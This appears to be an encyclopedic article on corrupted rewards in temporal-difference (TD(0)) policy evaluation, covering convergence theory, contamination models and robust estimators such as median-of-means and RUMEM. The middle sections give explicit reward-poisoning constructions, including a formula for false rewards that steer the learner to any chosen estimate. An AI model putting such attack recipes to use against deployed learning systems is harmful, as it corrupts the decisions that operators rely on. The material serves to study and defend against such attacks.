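# Corrupted rewards in temporal-difference policy evaluation, and versions of TD(0) that resist them

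## Policy evaluation, TD(0) and the ways a reward can be corrupted

Richard Sutton introduced temporal-difference (TD) learning in 1988. It is a family of algorithms in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with decisions that bring rewards over time. TD(0), the simplest of these algorithms, estimates how much reward a fixed way of behaving will collect in the long run. It needs only a stream of observed states and rewards, not a model of the environment. Because it in effect averages what it observes, a small share of false rewards, from a broken sensor or a tampered signal, can pull its estimate far from the truth. Researchers have proposed modified versions of TD(0) and compare them with how the ordinary algorithm performs on uncorrupted data, though they differ in how they define a corrupted reward.

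### Values and the Bellman equation

A machine is either running or jammed. It earns a reward of 1 for each hour it runs and 0 for each hour it is jammed. A running machine jams by the next hour with probability 0.1. Whenever it is jammed, the operator calls the same mechanic, who clears the jam within the hour with probability 0.5. Running and jammed are the *states*, and always calling this mechanic is the *policy*. Once the policy is fixed, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state, so the states form a Markov chain.

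Policy evaluation is the task of working out what each state is worth under that policy. The value of a state s is the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s ]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten hours away counts for about a third of an immediate one. Values obey the Bellman equation, which equates the value of a state with its expected immediate reward R(s) plus the discounted expected value of the next state:

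V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) V(s′), summing over next states s′

For the machine this gives two equations in two unknowns:

V(running) = 1 + 0.9 × [0.9 V(running) + 0.1 V(jammed)]

V(jammed) = 0 + 0.9 × [0.5 V(running) + 0.5 V(jammed)]

The solution is 8.59 for a running machine and 7.03 for a jammed one. Anyone who knows the probabilities and rewards can solve such equations directly. In reinforcement learning both are unknown, and there are often far too many states to store a separate value for each.

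### The TD(0) update

The usual remedy for the number of states is linear function approximation. Each state s has a known feature vector φ(s) with K entries, and the learner estimates the state's value as the inner product φ(s)ᵀθ, where θ is a vector of K parameters shared by all states. The theory assumes that no feature is a linear combination of the others, and it scales the features so that no φ(s) is longer than 1. After each transition from s_t to s_{t+1} with reward r_t, TD(0) changes θ as follows:

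θ_{t+1} = θ_t + α_t [ r_t + γφ(s_{t+1})ᵀθ_t − φ(s_t)ᵀθ_t ] φ(s_t)

The term in brackets, the temporal difference, is the difference between the old estimate for s_t and a new estimate, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The step size α_t sets how far θ moves to reduce this difference.

Suppose each of the machine's two states has its own feature, so θ is a table of two values. Both values start at zero, and the step size is 0.1. The machine runs for an hour, earns a reward of 1 and is still running. The temporal difference is 1, and the estimate for "running" rises to 0.1. In the next hour the machine earns 1 again and then jams. The temporal difference is 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.1 = 0.9, and the estimate rises to 0.19.

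The direction of the update is a linear function of θ plus a term without θ:

g_t(θ) = A_t θ + b_t, with A_t = γφ(s_t)φ(s_{t+1})ᵀ − φ(s_t)φ(s_t)ᵀ and b_t = φ(s_t) r_t

The matrix A_t contains only features and transitions. Maity and Mitra (2025) point out in *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* that rewards enter only through b_t. An adversary who controls rewards but not states cannot change A_t, but the TD(0) update puts no limit on b_t. If the machine's output meter had read 1,000 in the first hour, the value estimate would have jumped to 100. Maity and Mitra's defence leaves A_t as it is and replaces b_t with an estimate built from past data.

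In the long run the chain visits each state s with a fixed frequency π(s). For the machine these frequencies are 5/6 running and 1/6 jammed. Averaging A_t and b_t under them gives Ā and b̄, where b̄ = Σ π(s)φ(s)R(s). TD(0) has nowhere left to go, on average, when Āθ + b̄ = 0, so the clean solution is

θ* = −Ā⁻¹ b̄

(Some papers define the matrix with the opposite sign, which removes the minus.) This θ* solves the *projected* Bellman equation. If we apply the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to the estimated values, then project the result onto the functions that the features can express, we get the same values back. The projection picks the function with the smallest mean squared difference from the result, with states weighted by π.

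If the features can express the true value function, θ* reproduces it exactly. Otherwise an approximation error remains. For example, if the machine has one feature instead of two, equal to 1 when running and 0.8 when jammed, then Ā = −0.097, b̄ = 0.833 and θ* = 8.59, which gives the jammed state a value of 6.87 instead of 7.03. In general, the error of θ* is at most 1/(1−γ) times the smallest error the features allow. *A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (Bhandari, Russo and Singal, 2018) gives the sharper factor 1/√(1−γ²). For γ = 0.9, the factors are 10 and about 2.3. More data does not remove this error. The guarantees below, and nearly all those for corrupted rewards, concern only the distance to θ* and do not include the approximation error.

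### What ordinary TD(0) guarantees

The basic convergence result is from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*. They proved that θ_t converges to θ* with probability 1 if the data come from one endless trajectory of an irreducible and aperiodic chain (one that can get from any state to any other and does not cycle with a fixed period). The step sizes must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. Rewards must have a finite variance in the long run. The same update can diverge if the states come from a distribution other than the chain's own π. They also constructed a divergent example with a nonlinear approximation, which is one reason the theory uses linear features.

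Convergence with probability 1 gives no speed. Two quantities govern the speed. The first is ω, the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance matrix Σ π(s)φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ. With one feature per state, ω is the frequency of the rarest state, so 1/6 for the machine. With general features it is small when some direction of θ rarely shows up in the data. It matters because the average update ḡ(θ) = Āθ + b̄ pulls θ toward θ* with a strength that depends on it:

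(θ* − θ)ᵀ ḡ(θ) ≥ ω(1−γ) ‖θ* − θ‖²

The mixing time τ is the number of steps after which the state is nearly independent of where the chain started. Formally, it is the first time at which the total variation distance between the state's distribution and π falls below a chosen threshold, whatever the starting state. This distance is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any event. For a finite, irreducible and aperiodic chain, it shrinks geometrically, so the mixing time grows only logarithmically as the threshold is lowered. The machine takes 2 steps to come within 1/4 of π and 8 to come within 0.001.

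How these quantities combine is easiest to see in the proof by Mitra (2024), in *A Simple Finite-Time Analysis of TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. For a small constant step size α, and after the first τ steps, the expected squared error d_t = E‖θ_t − θ*‖² obeys

d_{t+1} ≤ (1 − αω(1−γ)) d_t + C α²τB

where C is a constant and B depends on the starting error, the size of θ* and the largest reward. The first term is the pull toward θ*. The other is noise, which adds up over time to about ατB/(ω(1−γ)). Setting α near log T/(ω(1−γ)T) for a run of T steps shrinks the starting error to order 1/T and leaves a squared error of about

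τB log T / (ω²(1−γ)²T)

This rate is the benchmark for the robust methods. It is the mixing time divided by T, up to logarithmic factors, with constants that depend on 1/ω² and 1/(1−γ)². These constants are large even for the two-state machine, where 1/(ω²(1−γ)²) is 3,600.

Bhandari and colleagues first proved rates of this kind, using a *projection* step that pulls θ back whenever it leaves a ball of fixed radius around the origin. The ball has to be large enough to contain θ*, which the user does not know. Srikant and Ying (2019) removed the projection in *Finite-Time Error Bounds For Linear Stochastic Approximation and TD Learning* and showed that, with a constant step size, the squared error falls geometrically to a level proportional to ατ and stays there. Mitra then gave a simpler proof by induction, also without projection, though the step size has to scale with 1/τ.

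Two papers from June 2026 improve on the benchmark. For independent data, *Fast and Robust Convergence Rate for TD(0) with Linear Function Approximation* (Kobeissi and Berthier, 2026) proves a 1/T rate that does not depend on ω, which earlier authors had thought generally out of reach. The rate applies to the squared error in the values, not in θ. For a single trajectory, *A Single Stepsize Suffices for Unprojected Linear TD(0)* (Lee and Orabona, 2026) obtains the smaller of two rates with one step-size rule that does not require knowing ω. Both papers use "robust" to mean that a rate does not depend on ω, not that it withstands false rewards.

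| Result | Data | Rewards | Squared error in | Rate, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhandari and colleagues | independent | bounded | θ | 1/(ω²(1−γ)²T) |
| Bhandari and colleagues | one trajectory, with projection | bounded | values | τ/(ω(1−γ)²T) |
| Mitra | one trajectory | bounded | values | τ/(ω²(1−γ)²T) |
| Kobeissi and Berthier | independent | finite second moment | values | 1/T, without ω |
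| Lee and Orabona | one trajectory | bounded | values | smaller of τ/√T and τ²/(ωT), with further factors of 1/(1−γ) |

The squared error ‖θ − θ*‖² is at most 1/ω times the mean squared difference between the values given by θ and θ*. A bound on that difference with a factor of 1/ω therefore gives a bound on the squared error in θ with a factor of 1/ω².

Corruption can violate the assumptions in the rewards column. Most of these proofs assume that every reward lies below a fixed ceiling r_max, and many treat the reward as a deterministic function of the state or transition. The ceiling limits the size of a single update to at most r_max + 2‖θ‖. Without it, the noise term in the recursion above has no bound. Kobeissi and Berthier need only a finite second moment, but this is still a condition on the rewards that reach the learner, and an adversary need not satisfy it.

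### Why one trajectory is harder than independent data

If each observation is drawn independently from the long-run distribution, θ_t is independent of the next observation, and the average update direction is ḡ(θ_t). The analysis is then almost the same as for stochastic gradient descent. On a single trajectory, θ_t depends on the states just visited, which also influence s_t. The expected update direction given θ_t is then no longer ḡ(θ_t), so the noise is biased.

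The standard way around this is to use the parameter from τ steps earlier, θ_{t−τ}, which is nearly independent of s_t. If the updates since then were not too large, θ has moved only a distance of order ατ, so the bias is small. Lee and Orabona explain that this reasoning risks being circular, because bounding the updates requires a bounded θ, which is part of what one wants to prove. Projection avoids the circularity by forcing θ to stay bounded, and the later proofs avoid it by showing that θ stays bounded without projection.

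Dependence between observations mostly introduces a factor of τ. Bhandari and colleagues describe τ consecutive observations as worth roughly one independent sample. Assuming independent data is sometimes realistic. Kobeissi and Berthier note that the Go program AlphaGo Zero drew its training positions from a store of 500,000 games, so two successive draws rarely came from the same game. When rewards are corrupted, dependence adds another difficulty, because the standard tools of robust statistics assume that the uncorrupted data are independent.

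### Four kinds of bad reward

In *bounded manipulation*, the mildest kind of attack, the attacker can alter every reward, but by at most Δ. A meter that consistently reads 3% high has this effect, as does an intruder on a communication channel who keeps each change below an alarm limit. Since the discounted weights add up to 1/(1−γ), the value of any state shifts by at most Δ/(1−γ). However, no single reward looks suspicious, and there are no clean rewards to compare it with.

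*Huber contamination*, named after the statistician Peter Huber, limits how often rewards are corrupted but not what values they take. In Maity and Mitra's version, each reward is corrupted with probability ε < 1/2, independently of the past. The learner then sees a draw from an arbitrary distribution instead of the true reward. The adversary knows the whole decision problem and may choose a different distribution for each state and time, but it cannot choose which rewards are corrupted. Maity and Mitra's motivating examples are power grids and networks of robots, where sensors can fail or be attacked. With ε = 0.01 and 10,000 observations, about 100 rewards are corrupted, with a standard deviation of about 10, and they are spread across the states in proportion to how often the chain visits them.

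Under *strong contamination*, the adversary sees the data before choosing which fraction ε of the rewards to replace. Someone could do this with write access to a stored log or control of a channel that holds messages before passing them on. The difference from the Huber model is largest for rare states. If the chain spends 1% of its time in some state and ε is 0.01, a strong adversary can replace every reward observed there, whereas under Huber contamination about 99% of those rewards would remain uncorrupted.

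Heavy-tailed rewards can take extreme values without an adversary. Cayci and Eryilmaz (2023), in *Provably Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, give as examples the transmission times in wireless networks and the running times of programs that solve logical satisfiability problems, both of which can have infinite variance. They assume only that the moment of order 1 + p is finite for some p between 0 and 1 (p = 1 means finite variance). In a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and tail index 1.4, about one draw in 25 exceeds 10 and one in 630 exceeds 100, but the mean is only 3.5. Discarding extreme rewards removes error if an adversary produced them, but introduces error here because these are genuine and belong in b̄. Nobody can tell from a single large reward which case applies. Maity and Mitra allow both problems at once, with genuine rewards of bounded mean and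 finite variance mixed with arbitrary false ones.

### Error and squared error

Papers on corrupted rewards state some results for the error ‖θ − θ*‖ and others for its square, occasionally within the same paper. Maity and Mitra prove an upper bound on the squared error with a term proportional to ε, and a lower bound on the unsquared error proportional to √ε. Both describe the same dependence on ε. Below, √ε always refers to the error and ε to the squared error. If ε = 0.01, these are 0.1 and 0.01, ignoring constants. The rates in the table are also for squared errors, so with an amount of data T, a rate of 1/T means that the error falls as 1/√T, and a rate of 1/√T means that it falls as 1/T^(1/4).

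## What corrupted rewards do to ordinary TD(0)

When a small share of the rewards is falsified, TD(0) still converges, but to the wrong parameter vector. An adversary who can make the false rewards large enough can choose that vector. Maity and Mitra proved this in a few lines for Huber contamination.

### Where TD(0) converges under attack

Let Φ be the matrix whose row for state s is φ(s)ᵀ, D the diagonal matrix of the long-run state frequencies π(s), and R the vector of expected rewards. Then b̄ = ΦᵀDR, and the clean solution is θ* = −Ā⁻¹ΦᵀDR.

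Maity and Mitra consider a simple adversary and rewards without noise. In state s, the learner receives the genuine reward R(s) with probability 1−ε and a fixed false reward C(s) with probability ε. The expected reward that it observes is therefore

R̃(s) = (1−ε)R(s) + εC(s)

The attack leaves the features and transitions alone, so Ā stays the same. The convergence theorem of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy still applies. Since the coin toss that decides whether a reward is false does not depend on the past, the state and the toss together form a Markov chain, and the observed reward is a bounded function of the two. With step sizes that shrink as the theorem requires, θ_t converges with probability 1 to the solution of Āθ + ΦᵀDR̃ = 0. Writing out R̃ gives

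θ̃* = (1−ε)θ* + ε(−Ā⁻¹ΦᵀDC)

The vector in brackets is what TD(0) would learn if every reward were false. It has a weight of only ε, but nothing limits its length. To send TD(0) to a chosen point w, the adversary can use

C_w = (1/ε) D⁻¹Φ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Ā [(1−ε)θ* − w]

When we put C_w into the formula for θ̃*, the matrices cancel and leave w. The inverses exist because the chain visits every state and no feature is a linear combination of the others. Because of the factor 1/ε, an adversary who can corrupt rewards a tenth as often needs false rewards about ten times as large.

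The formula is easier to read when each state has its own feature. It then reduces to

C_w = (1/ε) [(I − γP)w − (1−ε)R]

where P is the matrix of transition probabilities. The term (I − γP)w contains the rewards that would make w the true value function, and the adversary sets the false rewards so that the observed averages equal them. Take the machine that earns 1 per hour when running and 0 when jammed, with values of 8.59 and 7.03. Suppose the adversary wants the estimates to be 7 for running and 9 for jammed. The average rewards would have to be 0.52 and 1.8. With ε = 0.01, false readings of −47 when the machine runs and 180 when it is jammed achieve this, and TD(0) learns that a jammed machine is worth more than a running one.

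When there are fewer features than states, the adversary can reach any w without corrupting rewards in every state. The attack affects θ only through the K numbers in ΦᵀDC, so access to any K states with linearly independent feature vectors is enough. In a problem with 100 states and 10 features, the adversary needs only 10 such states. To reach a chosen w exactly, it must know the whole decision problem, as the Huber model assumes it does, but it can do damage without full knowledge.

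If the false and genuine rewards are both random rather than fixed, the limit is the same, with C(s) as the mean false reward in state s, provided that all the variances are finite. However, an adversary who keeps changing C can prevent θ_t from converging.

Other methods share this weakness with TD(0). A method that estimated Ā and b̄ by averaging the same data and solved the equations directly would also arrive at θ̃*. Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, found a similar weakness in methods that evaluate one policy from data collected under another. They designed their attacks with influence functions, which measure how strongly an estimate responds to a small change in the data. Even small perturbations caused large errors in many of the existing methods.

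### Two worked attacks

In the smallest example, a single state always returns to itself and gives a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, its value is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If a false reward of −99 replaces the true one with probability ε = 0.01, the average observed reward is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−99) = 0, so the estimate goes to 0.

When the estimate is 0, a genuine reward produces a temporal difference of 1 and a false one produces −99. On average, 99 genuine rewards occur for each false one, so their effects cancel and the estimate has no tendency to return to 10. A false reward of 101 would instead bring the estimate to 20. With ε = 0.001, the false reward would have to be −999 to bring the estimate to 0.

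False rewards in one state can also spoil the estimate for another. To see this, take two states, A and B, each followed by A or B with probability 1/2. There is a single feature, equal to 0.5 in A and 1 in B. The rewards are −1.4 in A and 2.6 in B, and γ = 0.9. The average next feature is 0.75, so

Ā = 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.75 − (0.5² + 1²)/2 = −0.11875

b̄ = (0.5 × (−1.4) + 1 × 2.6)/2 = 0.95

This gives θ* = 0.95/0.11875 = 8 and values of 4 for A and 8 for B, which are also the true values.

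The adversary now replaces 1% of the rewards in A with −201.4 and leaves B alone. The average reward in A falls from −1.4 to −3.4, b̄ falls to 0.45, and θ goes to 0.45/0.11875, or about 3.79. The estimate for A drops from 4 to 1.89, and the estimate for B drops from 8 to 3.79, although every reward in B is genuine. A false reward of −381.4 in A, at the same 1% rate, would bring both estimates to 0.

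The damage reaches B in two ways. First, A and B share the parameter θ, so any change to θ made in A also changes the estimate for B. Setting γ to 0 isolates this effect, since future rewards then do not count, and the estimate for B still falls from 1.52 to 0.72. Second, the TD(0) update uses estimates for later states. B leads to A half the time, so a lower estimate for A also lowers the estimate for B. This happens even if each state has its own parameter. In that case the attack moves the estimates further than it does with the shared feature, to −7 for A and −1 for B. Function approximation therefore does not always make an attack worse, though it can spread the damage to states that would otherwise have been safe.

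### How far a limited attack can move the estimates

Theorem 1 of Maity and Mitra places no limit on the false rewards. Huang and Zhu (2020), in *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning*, asked what an adversary can achieve when the false rewards are bounded. They use costs instead of rewards, which doesn't change the mathematics. Their adversary may falsify every cost, not just a share ε, but must give the same false cost whenever the same state, action and next state occur. They call any attack that meets this condition "stealthy", however large the false costs are. If the false costs are also bounded, the algorithm is guaranteed to converge.

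Their result covers TD(λ), the family that includes TD(0). TD(λ) applies each temporal difference to the current state and those visited earlier, with a weight that shrinks by a factor of γλ for each step back. TD(0) applies it only to the current state. With λ = 1, the method in effect learns from the observed discounted sum of rewards, without relying on estimates for later states.

Let η(s) be the change in the expected reward of state s. Huang and Zhu measure changes by ‖x‖_D, the square root of the average of x(s)² with states weighted by their frequencies π(s). For every λ, the estimated values under attack differ from those without it by at most

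‖Φθ̃* − Φθ*‖_D ≤ ‖η‖_D / (1−γ)

For TD(0) the argument is short. Let Δ be the change in the estimated values and Π the projection onto the functions that the features can express. Subtracting the projected Bellman equation without the attack from the one with it gives

Δ = Π(η + γPΔ)

Neither Π nor P can increase the weighted norm, so ‖Δ‖_D ≤ ‖η‖_D + γ‖Δ‖_D, and rearranging gives the bound. For other values of λ, the attack's norm is multiplied by at most 1/(1−γλ), and the effective discount factor becomes γ(1−λ)/(1−γλ). Combining these gives the same bound because λ cancels. Huang and Zhu's printed proof omits Π, which is valid only when there are as many features as states, but the bound holds with Π included.

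Huang and Zhu conclude that the choice of λ does not affect the algorithm's robustness. This is true of the worst case that the bound describes, but not of every problem. In the example with states A and B, the attack moves θ from 8 to 3.79 under TD(0) and to −3.6 under TD(1). The weighted change in the values is about 3.3 under TD(0) and 9.2 under TD(1), while the bound is 14.1 for both. The results differ because the feature can express the true values but can only approximate the values that the falsified rewards imply, and the approximation depends on λ.

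λ does affect the approximation error, which adds to the effect of the attack. The factor of 1/√(1−γ²) for TD(0) falls to 1 at λ = 1.

Huang and Zhu illustrated the bound with a random walk on a line of 20 states. The process moves left or right with equal probability, and at either end it stays put half the time. Costs rise from 1 to 10 over the first ten states and fall from 10 to 1 over the others. The discount factor is 0.9, and the learner fits a quadratic function of the state's position, with 3 parameters. They ran TD(0) and TD(1) on the same trajectory of 100,000 steps, and both came fairly close to the true values. When they changed only the cost of state 20, from 1 to 20, both algorithms gave poor estimates at many other states as well.

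The size of the effect on TD(0) follows from its limit equation, which can be solved by hand here. The estimate rises by about 54.5 at state 20 and by 8.8 at state 1, at the opposite end, and it falls by 7.1 at state 7. If each state had its own parameter, the estimate for state 1 would rise by less than 0.02, because the walk seldom gets from there to state 20 before discounting makes the cost negligible. But all states share the quadratic's parameters, so fitting the false cost changes the estimates everywhere. The weighted change over all states is 20.4, about half the bound of 42.5. The change at state 20 alone exceeds 42.5, which is possible because the bound applies to an average. For a single state s, it only guarantees a change of at most ‖η‖_D/((1−γ)√π(s)), which is weak for states that the chain rarely visits.

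Huang and Zhu also generated 100 random falsifications and plotted the error of TD(1) against the size of each. The errors were consistent with the bound.

Huber contamination fits into this framework. Replacing a share ε of the rewards by C changes the expected rewards by η = ε(C − R), so

‖Φθ̃* − Φθ*‖_D ≤ ε‖C − R‖_D / (1−γ)

In the one-state example, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 100/0.1 = 10, exactly the distance the estimate moved, so the bound cannot be improved in general. The bound also implies that any consistent attack that moves the values by a distance d needs false rewards that differ from the genuine ones by at least (1−γ)d/ε in the weighted norm, so the factor 1/ε in C_w is not specific to that formula.

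The bound is useful when the learner knows the range of genuine rewards. The machine's hourly reward is always 0 or 1. If the learner raises every reading below 0 to 0 and lowers every reading above 1 to 1, no false reward can differ from the genuine one by more than 1. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the estimates then move by at most 0.1, and the attack with readings of −47 and 180 fails. This does not help if genuine rewards have no known upper limit, and it helps little if the limit is far above the typical reward.

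The error of ordinary TD(0) is therefore proportional to both ε and the size of the false rewards, and attacks below a certain size harm it no more than they harm a robust method. Maity and Mitra compare this term with the one for their own algorithm, Robust-TD, and call both O(ε), although the first is an error and the second is a squared error. The squared error of TD(0) is proportional to ε²‖C − R‖². The important difference is that this depends on C, while the guarantee for Robust-TD does not.

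### Why smaller steps remove the oscillation but not the bias

Maity and Mitra simulated the attack on a synthetic problem with 100 states, 10 features and γ = 0.5. They drew the rewards uniformly between 0 and 5 and added no noise. With probability ε = 0.001, the adversary injected a signal of 100/ε, or 100,000, regardless of the state. They averaged the squared error ‖θ_t − θ*‖² over 10 trials.

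With a constant step size of 0.1, the error kept oscillating widely. With step sizes of 1/t, it settled far above zero. The theory predicts both results. The attack raises the average reward in every state by about 100, compared with a genuine average of about 2.5. If each state had its own parameter, the estimates would end up about 100/(1 − 0.5) = 200 too high. The simulation uses one small problem and scales the attack to have the same average effect for every ε, so it illustrates the theorem more than it tests how TD(0) would perform under a realistic fault.

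The oscillation arises because the false rewards are rare and large. A false reward of 100,000 arrives about every 1,000 steps, and with a step size of 0.1 it can move θ by up to 10,000. In between, the rewards are all genuine and θ drifts back toward θ*. The point θ̃* is the average of this motion, and θ_t may spend little time near it.

In the one-state example, when the estimate is 10, a false reward of −99 produces a temporal difference of −100. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate drops by 10, and recovering half of that drop takes 69 genuine rewards. Another false reward arrives every 100 steps on average.

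| Constant step size | Steps to recover half of a drop | Long-run mean of the estimate | Long-run standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 69 | 0 | 7.1 |
| 0.01 | 693 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 0.001 | 6,931 | 0 | 0.7 |

A smaller step size averages over more rewards, so the estimate fluctuates less. But the proportion of false rewards in the average stays the same, so the estimate's mean is 0 instead of 10 for every step size.

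Li, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Parameter-Free Temporal Difference Learning*, give a general bound for independent data that separates these effects. With a constant step size α of at most (1−γ)/8, the expected squared distance to the fixed point after T steps is at most

exp(−α(1−γ)ωT) × (initial squared distance) + 2ασ²/((1−γ)ω)

where σ² is the mean squared length of the update at the fixed point. Li and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, but their argument for this bound needs only a finite σ². It therefore also applies to contaminated rewards, with θ̃* as the fixed point. The term that remains as T grows is proportional to α and so vanishes as the step size shrinks. The distance from θ̃* to θ* appears nowhere in the bound.

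The attack also increases σ². To shift the average reward by m, the adversary must make each false reward differ from the genuine one by about m/ε, which adds about m²/ε to the variance of the rewards. For the same shift, a rarer attack therefore causes larger oscillations. In Maity and Mitra's simulation, m is 100 and the added variance is about 10 million.

Diminishing steps remove the oscillation altogether. As Srikant and Ying recount, TD(0) then follows the differential equation dθ/dt = Āθ + b̄ to its only equilibrium. Contamination replaces b̄ with ΦᵀDR̃, which moves the equilibrium to θ̃*. Convergence can be very slow with steps of exactly 1/t. In the one-state example, the influence of the starting value shrinks only as t^(−0.1), so halving it takes a run about 1,000 times as long. The same slowness occurs with clean rewards.

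Averaging the iterates does not remove the error caused by false rewards either. Kobeissi and Berthier's 1/T rate applies to the average of all past θ_t under a constant step size. It requires a finite second moment, a condition that bounded false rewards satisfy. On independent data, the averaged estimate therefore converges to θ̃* instead of θ*, still at a 1/T rate but with a constant that grows with the variance of the false rewards.

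A constant step size can also produce a bias, which is easy to confuse with the effect of an attack. *Bias and Extrapolation in Markovian Linear Stochastic Approximation with Constant Stepsizes* (2022) shows that on independent data, the long-run mean of θ_t is exactly the fixed point. On a single trajectory, the two can differ. Zeng, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Self-Normalized Inference for Constant-Stepsize Temporal-Difference Learning under Markovian Sampling*, reduce the difference by running TD(0) twice on the same data, with step sizes α and 2α. They double the estimate from the run with step size α and subtract the other, which cancels the part of the bias proportional to α. If the rewards are contaminated, this correction brings the estimate closer to θ̃*, not to θ*.

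Zeng and colleagues also construct confidence regions for the estimated values. Their theory requires bounded rewards, and an adversary's fixed false rewards are bounded. With enough contaminated data and a suitably small step size, the regions would shrink around the values given by θ̃*, so a narrow region is not evidence that the rewards are genuine.

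## Estimating a mean from a corrupted Markov chain

TD(0) in effect learns b̄ by averaging the products φ(s_t)r_t, so each of the K entries of b̄ is the mean of one number per time step. A robust version of TD(0) must therefore estimate these means when some of the numbers are corrupted and all come from one trajectory. Maity and Mitra built theirs on median-of-means, an estimator from the 1980s.

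### Median-of-means

Suppose a learner divides fifteen genuine rewards into five buckets of three. A sensor fault then turns the 0 in bucket 2 into 1,000.

| Bucket | Genuine rewards | Mean | Mean after the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 4, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 334.3 |
| 3 | 3, 1, 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0, 2, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 7, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 |

The average of the fifteen genuine rewards is 2. The fault raises it to 68.7, and a larger false value would raise it further. Statisticians measure this weakness by the *breakdown point*, the smallest share of false data that can push an estimate to infinity. The median has a breakdown point of 1/2. For the average of N genuine observations it is 1/(N+1), the worst possible value, as Lecué and Lerasle (2017) note in *Robust machine learning by median-of-means*.

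The median of the fifteen rewards is 1 both before and after the fault, so the false value does not change it. But a few large rewards raise the mean above the median, and policy evaluation requires the mean because a value function adds up expected rewards.

Median-of-means averages the rewards in each bucket and takes the median of the bucket means. In the example, it gives 2 before the fault and 3 after it. The estimate would still be 3 if the false reward were a million, because a false reward changes only its own bucket's mean. It also stays at 3 if a second false reward of 1,000 replaces the 0 in bucket 4. A third one in bucket 1 would corrupt a majority of the buckets and raise the estimate to 334. If all three fell into the same bucket, they would corrupt only that bucket.

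With L buckets, the estimator withstands false values wherever they fall, as long as there are fewer than L/2 of them. More buckets therefore protect against more false values, but the buckets can become too small. With one observation in each, the estimator is just the median again. *Generalization Bounds in the Presence of Outliers* (Laforgue, Staerman and Clémençon, 2020) describes this trade-off.

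Median-of-means was popular well before anyone used it against adversaries, because it also works on heavy-tailed data. If the data have standard deviation σ and nothing else is known about them, the average of N observations can miss the mean by about σ/√(δN) with probability δ. Median-of-means reduces this error to about σ√(log(1/δ)/N). For δ = 0.001, this replaces the factor 1/√δ ≈ 32 with √log(1/δ) ≈ 2.6.

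### RUMEM

A bucket of consecutive readings from a Markov chain is less reliable than a bucket of independent readings. In the machine example, all the readings in a bucket may come from one long jam. RUMEM (Robust Univariate Mean Estimator for Markovian Data), Maity and Mitra's version of the estimator, addresses this by discarding most of the data.

Their setting is a chain that starts in its long-run distribution π. In state x the learner observes a random number with mean F(x), where |F(x)| ≤ ψ, and variance at most ρ². These numbers are subject to Huber contamination with probability ε. The target f̄ is the average of F(x) under π. Given N observations, RUMEM works as follows:

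1. Keep every τ-th observation, which leaves about n = N/τ.
2. Divide these into L buckets of equal size.
3. Return the median of the bucket means.

For a permitted failure probability δ, Maity and Mitra choose

τ = ⌈τ_mix log₂(6N/δ)⌉

L = ⌈12ε′n + (256/7) log(N/δ)⌉, with ε′ = ε + (32/(3n)) log(24/δ)

Here τ_mix is the mixing time for a threshold of 1/4. If N ≥ 4Lτ, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

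|estimate − f̄| ≤ C max{ψ, ρ} ( √ε + √(τ log(N/δ)/N) )

where C is a constant. The second term has the usual form for N/τ independent observations and vanishes as data accumulate. The first is the error floor.

The user must supply ε and τ_mix, neither of which is usually known. The condition N ≥ 4Lτ also limits ε. Since L is at least 12εN/τ, the condition fails for every N when ε exceeds 1/48 (about 2%), although the contamination model allows any ε below 1/2. Maity and Mitra require ε ≤ 1/192 when they apply the theorem to TD(0).

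The constants are large. For the two-state machine, which has τ_mix = 2, setting ε = 0.005 and δ = 0.01 means the condition first holds at about 493,000 observations, or 56 years of hourly readings. At that point τ is 57, so RUMEM keeps about 8,650 readings and groups them into about 2,160 buckets of four.

### Why the estimator works

Maity and Mitra first remove the dependence between states with a *coupling*, an idea they take from Dorfman and Levy. They construct a second sequence of n states, drawn independently from π, that is usually identical to the n states RUMEM keeps. The probability that the two sequences differ anywhere is at most n − 1 times the chain's distance from π after τ steps. This distance at least halves every τ_mix steps, so a gap of log₂(6N/δ) mixing times brings the probability below δ/6. When the sequences agree, RUMEM returns the same answer for both, so the rest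 of the proof can treat the data as independent.

Each kept observation is false with probability ε, so about εn of them are false. By Bernstein's inequality, which bounds how far a sum of independent bounded variables strays from its mean, the number of false observations rarely exceeds 1.5ε′n. The extra term in ε′ keeps this bound reliable when ε is tiny. Since L is at least 12ε′n, the false observations spoil at most an eighth of the buckets.

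A clean bucket can still be inaccurate by chance. The genuine observations have a variance of at most 2 max{ψ, ρ}², counting both the noise and the differences between states. Chebyshev's inequality says that a random variable exceeds its mean by two standard deviations or more with probability at most 1/4. The condition N ≥ 4Lτ guarantees buckets of at least N/(4Lτ) observations, and two standard deviations of a bucket mean are then at most

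4√2 max{ψ, ρ} √(Lτ/N)

For the median to be too high by more than this margin, at least half of the L bucket means must be too high. At most L/8 of them are spoiled, so at least 3L/8 clean buckets must be too high by chance, although the expected number is at most L/4. Hoeffding's inequality, another bound on sums of independent variables, shows that the probability of this is exponentially small in L. The number of clean buckets is itself random, so Maity and Mitra apply the inequality for each possible number and add up the resulting bounds. The term (256/7) log(N/δ) in L brings the probability below δ/6. The same argument bounds the probability that the median is too low.

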